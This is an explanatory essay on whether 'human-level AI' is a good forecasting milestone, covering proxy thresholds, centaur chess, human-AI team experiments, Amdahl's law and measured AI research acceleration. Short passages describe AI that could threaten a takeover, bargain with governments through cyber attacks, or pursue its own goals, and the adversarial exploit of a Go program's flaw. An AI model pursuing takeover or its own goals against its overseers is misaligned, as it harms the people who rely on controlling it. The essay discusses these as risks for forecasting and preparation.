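Even if copies of an AI are cheap and plentiful, the supply of labour jumps only if AI becomes able to do all the remaining work at about the same time. That is unlikely because AI is much better at some skills than others. Grace noted in 2015 that an AI with the full set of human skills would already be far better than people at many of them, such as arithmetic. Employers would have been using AI for those skills for years by then.

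Suppose, in the accounting example, that AI takes over another tenth of the work each year. Output per human hour reaches twice its original level in the fifth year, five times in the eighth and ten times in the ninth. The last tenth matters most, as the argument from labour implies, but anyone who waited for it before calling the change dramatic would have missed a tenfold increase.

Economies would also take time to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, as electricity's did. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan added that AI has to learn to handle unusual cases, and that much of this learning must happen inside organisations doing real work. Cotra asked whether AI might instead learn general skills where data is plentiful and apply them where it is scarce.

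Narayanan's argument is convincing for the systems he had in mind, but I expect it to weaken as AI approaches human level in the demanding sense that includes learning.

Most new employees learn a company's unusual cases within months. An AI that learned as well as they do would take no longer, and Epoch AI notes that millions of copies could share what each had learned. Laws, habits and the supply of robots would still slow its adoption. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, describes the effect of AGI on jobs and wages as contested, and says it depends on adoption, regulation and the speed of progress.

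So the argument from labour supports a claim about what will be possible by the time AI can do every task cheaply, but it gives little reason to expect most of the change to happen on that date.

### Human level as a proxy

Ben Millwood, who describes himself as not much of an AI insider, thinks human level gets attention mainly because it stands in for other thresholds. He lists six, and says there may be more:

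- AI can speed up AI research, which might then feed on itself.
- AI can speed up other research, such as biotechnology.
- AI is capable enough to threaten to take over.
- AI can develop goals of its own and act on them.
- AI can transform the economy.
- AI may deserve moral consideration.

An AI that matched people at everything would clearly cross some of these thresholds, but Millwood thinks an AI essentially never has to do that to cross one. An AI that can automate 80% of jobs could disrupt society enormously while failing at the other 20%. To threaten or bargain with governments, an AI might need little more than the ability to carry out cyber attacks by itself. A lack of lasting memory might be the main thing that stops a system from pursuing its own goals, and developers could add memory with ordinary software around the model. Moral consideration is the clearest case, since most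 people think animals deserve some even though animals can't do many things people can.

Millwood argues that human level becomes a worse proxy as the thresholds approach. Suppose AI will be able to threaten a takeover in 20 years and will reach human level in 25. Using the human-level date to forecast the takeover threat gives an error of five years, or a quarter, which hardly matters given how uncertain such forecasts are. Eighteen years later, the threat is two years away and human level is seven, so the same five-year error means that most of the preparation comes too late.

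He concludes from this that something AI can't do is reassuring only if AI would need to do it to cause harm. A model that can't tell the time from an analogue clock has a real gap in its abilities, but breaking into a power company's computers doesn't require reading a clock.

### Winning without human skills

AI does not always need the skills that people need for a task, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. When a computer first beat the world's best chess players, the players very likely still had better intuition about which positions were promising. The computer won because it could search through far more sequences of moves.

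In Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture stones, programs overtook the best human players in the 2010s. Yet in 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat one of the strongest programs in 14 out of 15 games. He slowly built a large loop of stones around one of its groups while playing elsewhere as a distraction, and the program failed to respond until it was too late. A human player would have easily spotted the danger. Before those games, most people would have said that a program must be able to notice such a loop to beat a champion.

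These examples support Millwood's claim that AI could do research or seize power without some of the skills that people would use. The Go program beat champions despite its missing skill, but the gap mattered once someone found it, and people might find similar weaknesses in a dangerous AI. That offers a little comfort, but it would be unwise to count on it, because researchers found the Go program's flaw by using another program to search for it, and they could play as many games as they liked.

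### Too late to prepare for

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has written about which events AI forecasters should focus on, makes a related complaint about the AI Impacts version of HLMI. He says it is exactly defined but will come after the events worth paying attention to. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can already do the dangerous and disruptive ones, and a forecast of HLMI doesn't show when they first could.

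Stein-Perlman would like forecasters to pick events that track something people care about, are fairly easy to forecast, and depend only on the AI, not on the state of the world. It is hard to meet all three criteria. "Transformative AI", for example, usually means AI that brings about a change as large as the industrial revolution. He imagines an AI in 2025 that would take ten years to cause such a change and a better one in 2026 that would take only one. The 2026 system causes the change, but the 2025 system could have done so too, and the definition doesn't make clear whether it counts. He admits that he has no complete answer. He also quotes researcher Michael Aird's suggestion that it may be more useful to learn the order in which earlier capabilities will arrive and how much time will separate them.

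### Ord's cloud

Toby Ord thinks AGI is a useful idea that becomes less useful as AGI gets closer. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, he compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers at the bottom can see the cloud clearly and plan for it. As they climb, a faint haze slowly thickens until they can see only ten metres ahead, and they can't say when they entered the cloud. Later the haze thins, and eventually they all agree that they are above the cloud.

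Ord thinks the idea of the cloud was still useful to the hikers. Because they expected poor visibility, they sensibly roped themselves together, even though the cloud had no edge. But the idea helped them most while they were planning the route. He says of AGI that "it's already getting a bit misty", and notes that a piece in Nature in February 2026 argued that existing systems should count as AGI. Toner uses the same image and thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

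Ord prefers to forecast when AI will be capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. His examples are AI that could take over if its goals conflicted with ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. One reader objected that these three could happen at very different times and are just as vague as AGI. Ord agreed that they are vague and could happen at different times, but he wants to know when preparations must be finished, and he hasn't found a precise definition that identifies that deadline. The date when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, for example, might depend on a last few jobs that people keep for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

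He has a point, but it makes his forecast hard to score. Forecasters who want to be held to account need the more precise question, even if planners care more about the vaguer one.

### The case for a shorthand

Most public discussion has no room for a list of six thresholds. A reader who largely agreed with Millwood replied that people need some shorthand, and that "AGI" and "human-level AI" are well tested and fairly easy to understand. The reader added that more detailed terms could be saved for policy work and other specialist discussion. Lichfield, who wants people to drop the term AGI, concedes that it gets their attention.

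Toner answers that the shorthand "AGI" no longer has one meaning. Three people can agree that AGI is coming when one means a chatbot that can use tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works like a brain. She suggests that people say what they expect. Someone predicting a sudden change should name the cause, such as AI that is as adaptable as a human and could therefore permanently take people's jobs. Someone who only means that AI has a lot further to go can say "AI that's far more capable than what we have today".

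That seems right for anyone writing a rule or a forecast. It is less practical for a politician with thirty seconds on the radio. Cotra has observed that more exact phrases, such as "virtually all cognitive tasks", bore listeners, who still interpret them in very different ways. The shorthand does little harm when the message is only that large changes may be coming, but it is a problem for someone who has to act on it and must know which changes to expect and when.

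### As a trigger and as a forecast target

Human level is a bad trigger for safeguards because dangerous abilities may come first. If AI can carry out serious cyber attacks before it can do everything people do, a rule triggered by human level would take effect too late. Defining human level more carefully wouldn't fix the timing. The lesson from chess and Go makes such a rule even riskier, since officials could take false comfort from whatever AI still did badly. A rule triggered by a specific dangerous ability avoids both problems.

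Narayanan and Kapoor object to AGI as a trigger for a different reason. The first nuclear explosion was impossible to miss and had immediate effects, but they expect neither to be true of AGI, so they think a company's announcement of it should change nobody's plans. This is a strong argument against emergency measures that assume mass unemployment the following month, but a weaker one against safety measures, because a single copy of a dangerous system can do damage without spreading through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor do want early warning of AI that can improve itself, though they say definitions of AGI don't capture that ability.

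Vagueness and running costs are less serious problems, and forecasters can largely solve them by stating which people, which tasks and what price they mean. HLMI in the AI Impacts sense remains a reasonable forecast target for someone who wants to know when human labour could become unnecessary. It also gives other planners a latest date for some dangerous capabilities. If an ordinary team of people could do something dangerous, AI will be able to do it by the time HLMI arrives, and probably a good deal sooner.

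Vagueness also doesn't rule out every trigger. Ord's hikers could agree to rope up at the first sign of haze without agreeing on where the cloud began. Similarly, a government could decide to take precautions once well-informed people seriously disagreed about whether AI had reached human level, and such disagreement already exists.

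## When human contributions stop being useful

An AI can be better than every person at a task and still do better with a person's help. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, yet more than ten years later the best teams of people and programs were still stronger than programs playing alone. Human input stops being useful in a field when removing the people would raise its output. Researchers can test for human level by comparing AI with people, but to test for this later threshold they need to compare AI alone with AI and people together.

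A weaker partner can help if they are good at different things. A passenger who drives much worse than the driver may still notice a missed turn. The passenger's warnings become a nuisance once the driver hardly ever misses a turn and most of the warnings are wrong.

### Three periods and a budget

*Cyborg Periods* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) divides the history of a field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, although AI may start to be slightly useful. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI outperform both unaided people and AI alone. In the AI period, AI alone does about as well as a team, and human contributions are "negligible to negative". The paper's examples in 2023 were high-level decisions in organisations for the human period, programming and trading for the cyborg period, and chess and Go for the AI period. Fields move through these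 periods at different times, and some may never reach the AI period while others may jump straight to it.

"Negligible to negative" covers two different situations. A firm that keeps an employee whose contribution is negligible loses only his wages. If his contribution is negative, keeping him also makes the work worse.

A commenter on the post suggests telling the periods apart by the best way to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, all of it should go to people. In the cyborg period, it should be split between people and AI, and both would still get some of the money even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go to AI, and moving even one dollar to people would make the result worse.

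The budget test compares a person's contribution with what his wage could otherwise buy. Suppose an editor slightly improves a machine-written manual, but his fee would pay for fifty more machine drafts, the best of which would be better than his version. Dismissing him would make the manual worse if the publisher kept the fee, but better if it spent the fee on computing. The editor therefore fails the test even though he improves the manual, and an employer would care about that result.

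The commenter admits that the definition leaves some cases unclear. Artists and philosophers already use some weak AI in parts of their work, so someone has to decide what counts as the core of the project. It is also unclear how to count people who only say what they want. A couple who tell an architect how many bedrooms they need are giving her essential information, but most people wouldn't say they were helping to design the house. Ajeya Cotra largely avoids this problem in Planned Obsolescence by considering goals that one could explain to an alien, who could then judge whether they had been met. Examples include mining ore and sending something into space.

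### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra asks how much output a sector would lose if nobody could work in it. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100%. If people stopped farming, the combine harvesters would sit idle. If farmers instead lost their machines and had to work like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

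She names three milestones:

- Adequacy is the first point at which machines can produce some output in a sector with no people at all.
- Parity is the first point at which removing the AIs would cost the sector more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would raise output.

The table shows a hypothetical sector passing through these stages. At each stage, the sector's output with both people and AIs working is set to 100.

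| Stage | Output without people | Output without AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| At adequacy | 5 | 30 |
| Past parity | 40 | 20 |
| At supremacy | 104 | Not needed for the definition |

In the first row, the AIs are already valuable, because the sector's output would fall by 40 without them. But without people, production would stop entirely. At adequacy, the AIs could maintain a twentieth of normal output by themselves. Past parity, output would fall by 80 without the AIs and by 60 without the people. People are probably still better at many parts of the work at this stage, and the AIs would have to take over those parts if the people left. At supremacy, the people's involvement reduces the sector's output by 4.

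Cotra earlier defined the "full automation" of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. In the invented sector, output without people would have to be above 75, which falls between the last two rows. She calls the 25% figure arbitrary and describes the milestone as somewhat better than parity.

The definitions don't guarantee that order. A sector that produced 80 without people and 90 without AIs would pass the 25% test without reaching parity. This could happen if people and AIs could each nearly replace the other. That seems unlikely in AI research, where people would struggle to keep up if they lost AI systems that could do almost all the work.

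A sector can reach supremacy, as Cotra words it, while some people in it would still be useful. Suppose the sector produces 100 units with its present staff, 104 with nobody, and 106 with three supervisors. Removing everyone would raise output, which is enough for supremacy, but keeping three supervisors would raise it further. The budget test gives the better answer here because it checks whether the first dollar spent on people would raise output. Showing that human input has stopped being useful requires showing that no smaller staff would produce more than having none.

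Adequacy may be hard to notice because, as Cotra points out, nobody would bother to hand research over to machines that could only just do it. She thought that AI agents hadn't yet reached adequacy in AI research, and that without people they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still move the field forward a little over some years. She expects AI research to pass all three milestones within about five years.

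A test of any of these milestones also has to last long enough for the plans people made beforehand to run out. An AI laboratory that lost its staff on Monday might still seem to be doing well on Friday, because its computers would be running experiments that people had planned.

### Human-computer teams in chess

Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would now use chess programs without human help. Chess reached that point gradually, and the date it did so depends on how long the players have to think.

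From 1998 to 2002, organisers in León, Spain, held events in which some of the world's top chess players could consult computers. Eight online tournaments from 2005 to 2008 let entrants use any mixture of people and programs, a format known as freestyle chess. Arno Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, says that human-computer teams, called centaurs, came out ahead in those tournaments, although programs playing alone had some spectacular successes.

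The evidence on move quality is more mixed. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers alone from the same years, using Stockfish 4, a newer program, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for low average error. That would fit teams that usually found the best move but occasionally made a bad mistake.

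The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in 2013 that the best teams of people and programs had been stronger than programs alone around 2008, at 90 minutes a game, but that this might soon change. *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013) quotes him as saying that people had long since stopped adding anything in games of 30 or 60 seconds. Some commentators he cited thought that people were still useful when they had a day for each move. Human input can therefore stop being useful at different dates in the same game, depending on the time allowed, and a forecaster who uses this threshold has to state that time.

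Nickel directed a tournament in 2014 that tested the 90-minute case. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against programs running by themselves, a score of 56%. The centaurs had played White, which moves first, more often than the programs had. At the same scoring rates with each colour, they would have scored about 54% if both sides had played White equally often. With only 96 games, luck could explain a lead that small. One privately developed program, running on very powerful computers, had an even score against the centaurs.

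One of the tournament's games shows how a person could help. Black's programs rated a position as level, so he trusted them and exchanged queens. He missed a win that required sacrificing a rook for a benefit about ten moves later. In tests afterwards, Stockfish took three minutes to find the right first move, and Houdini, another leading program, took 80 minutes to show it at all. But when the testers entered that move and the obvious ones after it, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice in about half a minute. A person who suspected a win could have directed the program's search.

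By 2017, the difference between centaurs and programs was tiny. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* gives one participant's ratings after 20 rounds of a large tournament for both. A program called Zor was rated 2600, and the three best regular centaurs were rated 2587 to 2589. With a gap that small, the stronger side would be expected to score about 52%. The participant had corrected the results for blunders, mostly mouse slips, which probably overstates the centaurs' strength because such slips are one of the drawbacks of involving a person. After the tournament, he wrote in *$20,000 ICUC* that centaurs had taken the first two places but that their lead over the best programs was negligible. He thought playing as a centaur had become more a matter of style than strength.

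In December 2017, Google DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess within 24 hours and then convincingly beaten a champion program. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) concluded that people now added "absolutely nothing" to human-machine teams. That may have been nearly right, but AlphaZero's match was weak evidence for it because no human-machine team took part.

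*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern as saying that the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. Gwern thought it was irresponsible to cite centaurs as a reason not to worry about jobs. A reply objected that games with fixed rules and no hidden information are a poor guide to other work. Gwern answered that the people who promoted centaurs had started the generalising from chess.

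His date for Go may be too early. When Kellin Pelrine played the program in 2023, a human assistant could have helped it by watching for the loops of stones that it overlooked. The assistant would have had nothing to do against an opponent who didn't know about the flaw, so whether people are useful can depend on whether somebody is looking for the machine's weaknesses.

In centaur chess, the human partner used to decide which program to follow when two disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that a program now makes that choice.

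### The dispute over correspondence chess

If people can still add anything to the play of chess programs, it should be in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use whatever programs they like.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, says they can. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he denies that the best computers simply won, and says the new ideas in his recent games were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He thinks programs are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. His favourite example is a game in which he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn, a plan he says no computer would have found.

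But that game ended in a draw, and the results of the final don't support him well. Of its 136 games, 119 were draws. *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), by a player with an international correspondence title, counts only three of the other 17 as real wins, because one competitor withdrew and another resigned a level position. Two of those three came from one-move blunders. Edwards won two games. He says in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that one resulted from a clerical error. According to a comment in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, the other came from an opponent who quit the tournament. By contrast, ChessBase's *A 30 month tournament* reports that the winner of the 28th final won four games.

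Edwards describes two older wins in which he found strong moves that the programs of the time had missed, but he accepts that programs built on neural networks have since transformed the game. Strong correspondence tournaments now regularly end without a single win. He thinks long manoeuvres behind fixed pawns may be the main hope left for human players.

*Stockfish vs. Stockfish* goes further. It suggests that a centaur might be very slightly stronger than a program alone if the person is an expert, works hard and knows not to overrule the program in critical positions. But its author would expect virtually no chance of winning if he and Stockfish played a near-beginner who simply copied Stockfish's moves.

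The draws don't prove that people add nothing. Each side in a correspondence game has both a person and a program, so the games don't show how a program would do alone. And if correct play leads to a draw, a person's good contribution may never show up in the score. A more direct test would pit players using programs against programs alone in long games. Someone proposed this in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, with 100 players facing each of the three best programs at up to two hours a move. The proposer guessed that the people would have a slight advantage, if only by exploiting known bugs. Nobody in the discussion reported having tried it.

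It is also unclear what "alone" means. The programs in the 2014 tournament used opening moves that people had prepared and ran on computers that people had chosen. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players in ordinary chess, centaur chess and tournaments where programs made all the moves. Chess ability stopped predicting success once programs were involved, but lasting differences between competitors remained because some were better at choosing, adjusting and working with programs. Those skills were unrelated to chess ability or, in some cases, negatively correlated with it.

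The human role in chess shrank from playing the game to managing the program, and then to preparing it beforehand. On the available evidence, chess at ordinary speeds is in the AI period. Correspondence chess probably is too, in that any human advantage is negligible, but nobody has shown that a careful expert with days to think makes a program worse.

### Could a person who is free to defer do any harm?

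Another comment under *Cyborg Periods* argues that a centaur can never be weaker than its program, because the human can always play the move the program suggests. If that is right, human contributions might become worthless but never harmful, and no field would reach supremacy.

The argument works for a person who costs nothing, takes no time and knows exactly when to defer. Even then, it doesn't show that the person is useful, because someone who always defers adds nothing. Real people also cost money and take time. Nickel notes that centaurs need time to operate their programs, whereas a program playing alone can analyse without interruption while its opponent thinks. In fast share trading, programs react in under 10 milliseconds and people take about 250, so a trader who approved every suggestion at once would still ruin the strategy. These delays matter much less for slow decisions,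 such as whom to hire or how to design a product.

For slow decisions, the larger problem is that people override the AI when they shouldn't. In a hypothetical case from one reply to the argument, a person's advice is much worse than the AI's 99.9% of the time. The person's advice in the other 0.1% of cases could be valuable, but only if somebody can tell which cases those are.

A person who checks an AI's work can become harmful without getting any worse at checking. Suppose an AI answers 100,000 yes-or-no questions and a person reviews every answer. He catches 80% of the AI's mistakes and wrongly changes 1% of its correct answers.

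| AI's accuracy alone | Mistakes he corrects | Correct answers he spoils | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,000 | 900 | 97.1% |
| 99% | 800 | 990 | 98.8% |
| 99.9% | 80 | 999 | 99.0% |

He is a great help to the first AI, very slightly harmful to the second, and quite harmful to the third, where he multiplies the number of mistakes by ten. In general, if the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, and the checker catches a share $h$ of its mistakes and spoils a share $f$ of its correct answers, he improves accuracy only when

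$$h e > f(1-e)$$

With these figures, he stops helping when the AI reaches an accuracy of about 98.8%.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed cancer is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary scan, the human checker may be worth keeping for much longer. A sensible checker would also object less readily as the AI improved, though people may not actually do that.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

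In many experiments, people and AI working together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. They compared the teams with whichever did better alone, and expressed the difference in standard deviations so that they could combine tests with different scoring systems.

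On average, the human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Using only the stronger of the two would therefore have given better results on average, even though AI helped people.

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

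Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. Both used the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

- In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. They would have scored 73% if they had simply accepted every suggestion, so their overrides cost them four percentage points.
- In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. Here they corrected many more of the AI's mistakes than they introduced.

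Across the experiments, neither showing people how confident the AI was nor having it explain its answer made a significant difference.

On decision tasks like these, people tended to make the results worse once the AI was better than they were. In chess, the best teams of people and programs stayed ahead of programs alone for a decade or more after programs overtook people, probably in part because of how the teams worked. Freestyle players were enthusiasts who compared several programs and had an hour or more for each game, so they could study the most important positions deeply. In a typical experiment, the participant saw one suggestion and accepted or rejected it. A field's cyborg period may last longer if people learn to do something more useful than approve the machine's answers.

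The results for creative work give some support for that. When writing text or making images, teams of a person and an AI beat the better of the two working alone by 0.19 standard deviations. With only 34 measurements, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference from decision tasks, where teams fell short by 0.27, was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in the routine detail. Only three of the experiments divided a task in advance and assigned each part to the person or the AI. Those teams also seemed to do better than either alone, though the result wasn't statistically significant.

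These experiments tested much weaker AI than people use today, so they can't show whether a doctor or programmer still improves on the best current models. If the pattern has held, though, stronger AI will have increased the number of decision tasks where giving a person the final say lowers the score. Vaccaro and colleagues also needed separate scores for people and AI, so the experiments leave out any task that neither could do alone. A team could be indispensable for such a task without affecting their averages.

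## Whether the end of useful human input is the decisive point

There are two main reasons to treat the end of useful human input as decisive. The first is that as long as any part of the work needs people, they limit how fast all of it can go, so the biggest acceleration may come only when nobody is left in the process. The second is that people lose the power to stop an institution by refusing to cooperate once it runs entirely on machines.

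### How the slowest step limits the whole

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If AI does a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI works 50 times as fast as people. If AI does 90 days' worth of the work, it finishes in 1.8 days, but people still need 10 days for the rest. The project then takes 11.8 days, which is 8.5 times as fast. If AI does 99 days' worth, the project goes 34 times as fast, and if AI does all of the work, it goes 50 times as fast.

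These figures partly support both sides. A team that automates 90% of its work falls far short of a fiftyfold speed-up, because most of the remaining time is spent on human work. But automating the next 9% makes the project four times faster, while automating the last 1% makes it only about one and a half times faster. When AI works at this speed, most of the acceleration comes before human input ends.

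The last 1% matters far more if AI is much faster than that:

| Share of the work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 50 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |

The size of any jump at full automation depends on how fast AI is when it takes over the last human tasks. If AI is a thousand times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of a project speeds it up elevenfold, but if AI is only ten times as fast, it hardly makes a difference.

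Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but organisations change how they work. Suppose the head of a laboratory needs a day to pick the most promising of ten experiments. If experiments become cheap enough, the laboratory can skip the choice and run all ten. People can therefore stop slowing the work down even while they are still better than AI at their tasks.

The human share of the work can also grow. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, Arvind Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. He estimates that coding was perhaps a third of the work before AI. At that share, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks the other two parts are, if anything, expanding as AI speeds up coding.

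Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the AI agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

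Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the same research found agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If people had answered instantly, sessions could have finished up to five times sooner. Anthropic's work as a whole wouldn't necessarily have sped up that much, since an employee running several agents can answer the most important one and let the others wait. All these figures come from Anthropic and describe its own staff and product.

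### When the work is AI research

Speed matters most in AI research, because faster research produces better AI, which can then speed up research again. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI system that could replace any remote worker in AI research and development. They argue that soon after such a system existed, companies could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

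Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on two opposing forces. Better AI finds improvements faster, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software had probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which in their model means that progress would keep accelerating. The first AI able to do all the research might then lead to far more advanced AI within months, without more chips.

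Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, conclude that full automation isn't enough to guarantee this. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. With staff and chips fixed, progress keeps speeding up only if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. In simplified notation, their condition is

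$$a + b \times c > 1$$

Here $a$ is the direct effect of a 1% rise in efficiency on the rate of improvement, in per cent, as past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Efficiency also affects the rate of improvement through better AI. A 1% rise in efficiency improves AI's capabilities by $c$ per cent, and a 1% rise in capabilities speeds up research by $b$ per cent.

Suppose $a$ is 0.4, $b$ is 0.8 and $c$ is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and $b$ rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up by itself. The condition holds the number of human researchers fixed, but that number need not be zero. A self-sustaining acceleration could therefore begin while people are still useful, or fail to begin after they no longer are.

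The end of useful human input may not be the decisive point, because people aren't the only bottleneck. Researchers also need chips for experiments, data, and time to train each new model. A three-month training run takes just as long if an AI starts it. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past, so these delays might shrink too.

Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Training would still need just over half as much computing power as before, because the other stage hasn't changed. Amdahl's law limits savings in computing power as well as in human work, and it would still apply after AI had replaced the last human researcher.

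In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make an argument that places the big change before the end of useful human input. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total thinking grows more than 500 times faster. Suppose, for illustration, that people supply 100 units of research, growing by 4% a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing 25-fold each year. The total rises from 101 units to 129 after one year and 733 after two.

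The surge comes when AI's contribution overtakes people's, while people are still contributing more than ever. If this model is right, parity matters more than supremacy. But adding the two contributions assumes that AI can do any part of the research. If it can't, the remaining human tasks limit the total, as in Amdahl's law.

### Where AI research stands

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR had access to results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in research, but was very unsure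 of that figure. Researchers still used Claude mainly as an assistant, and progress didn't yet depend on its autonomous work.

If that is right, progress doubled well before human input stopped being useful. This is unsurprising given Amdahl's law, because if AI is 50 times as fast as people, automating 51% of the work is enough to double the speed. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. A person can feel that much faster at the tasks AI helps with while the whole company speeds up far less.

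Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR also cautioned that its measure could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

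A twofold acceleration is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety assessments. In August, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR's later finding doesn't necessarily contradict that, because METR compared the pace with an earlier period, not with research done without AI. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own index of test results. If greater use of AI caused 80% of that increase, the pace without it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace, so AI made research about 1.6 times as fast. The same calculation gives just over 2 times at the top of the interval. Researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so the full effect could be larger. Anthropic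 has promised its own report on where it stands.

#### Claims from the companies

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that as of August Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

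These figures are self-reported, and Claude did the rating. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The 26% also can't be used as $f$ in Amdahl's law, because a human still supervises each of those tasks and the index doesn't measure how long that takes.

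In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post called Research acceleration that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by that month. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even if OpenAI's claim is correct, the intern is a very long way from the point where its supervisors can add nothing useful.

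Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to sustain itself, and that each point had raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, gains of 9% would multiply productivity by 2.4, while gains of 15% would multiply it by 4. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain and relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and that the 9% figure seems to have been rising.

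#### Two rejected papers

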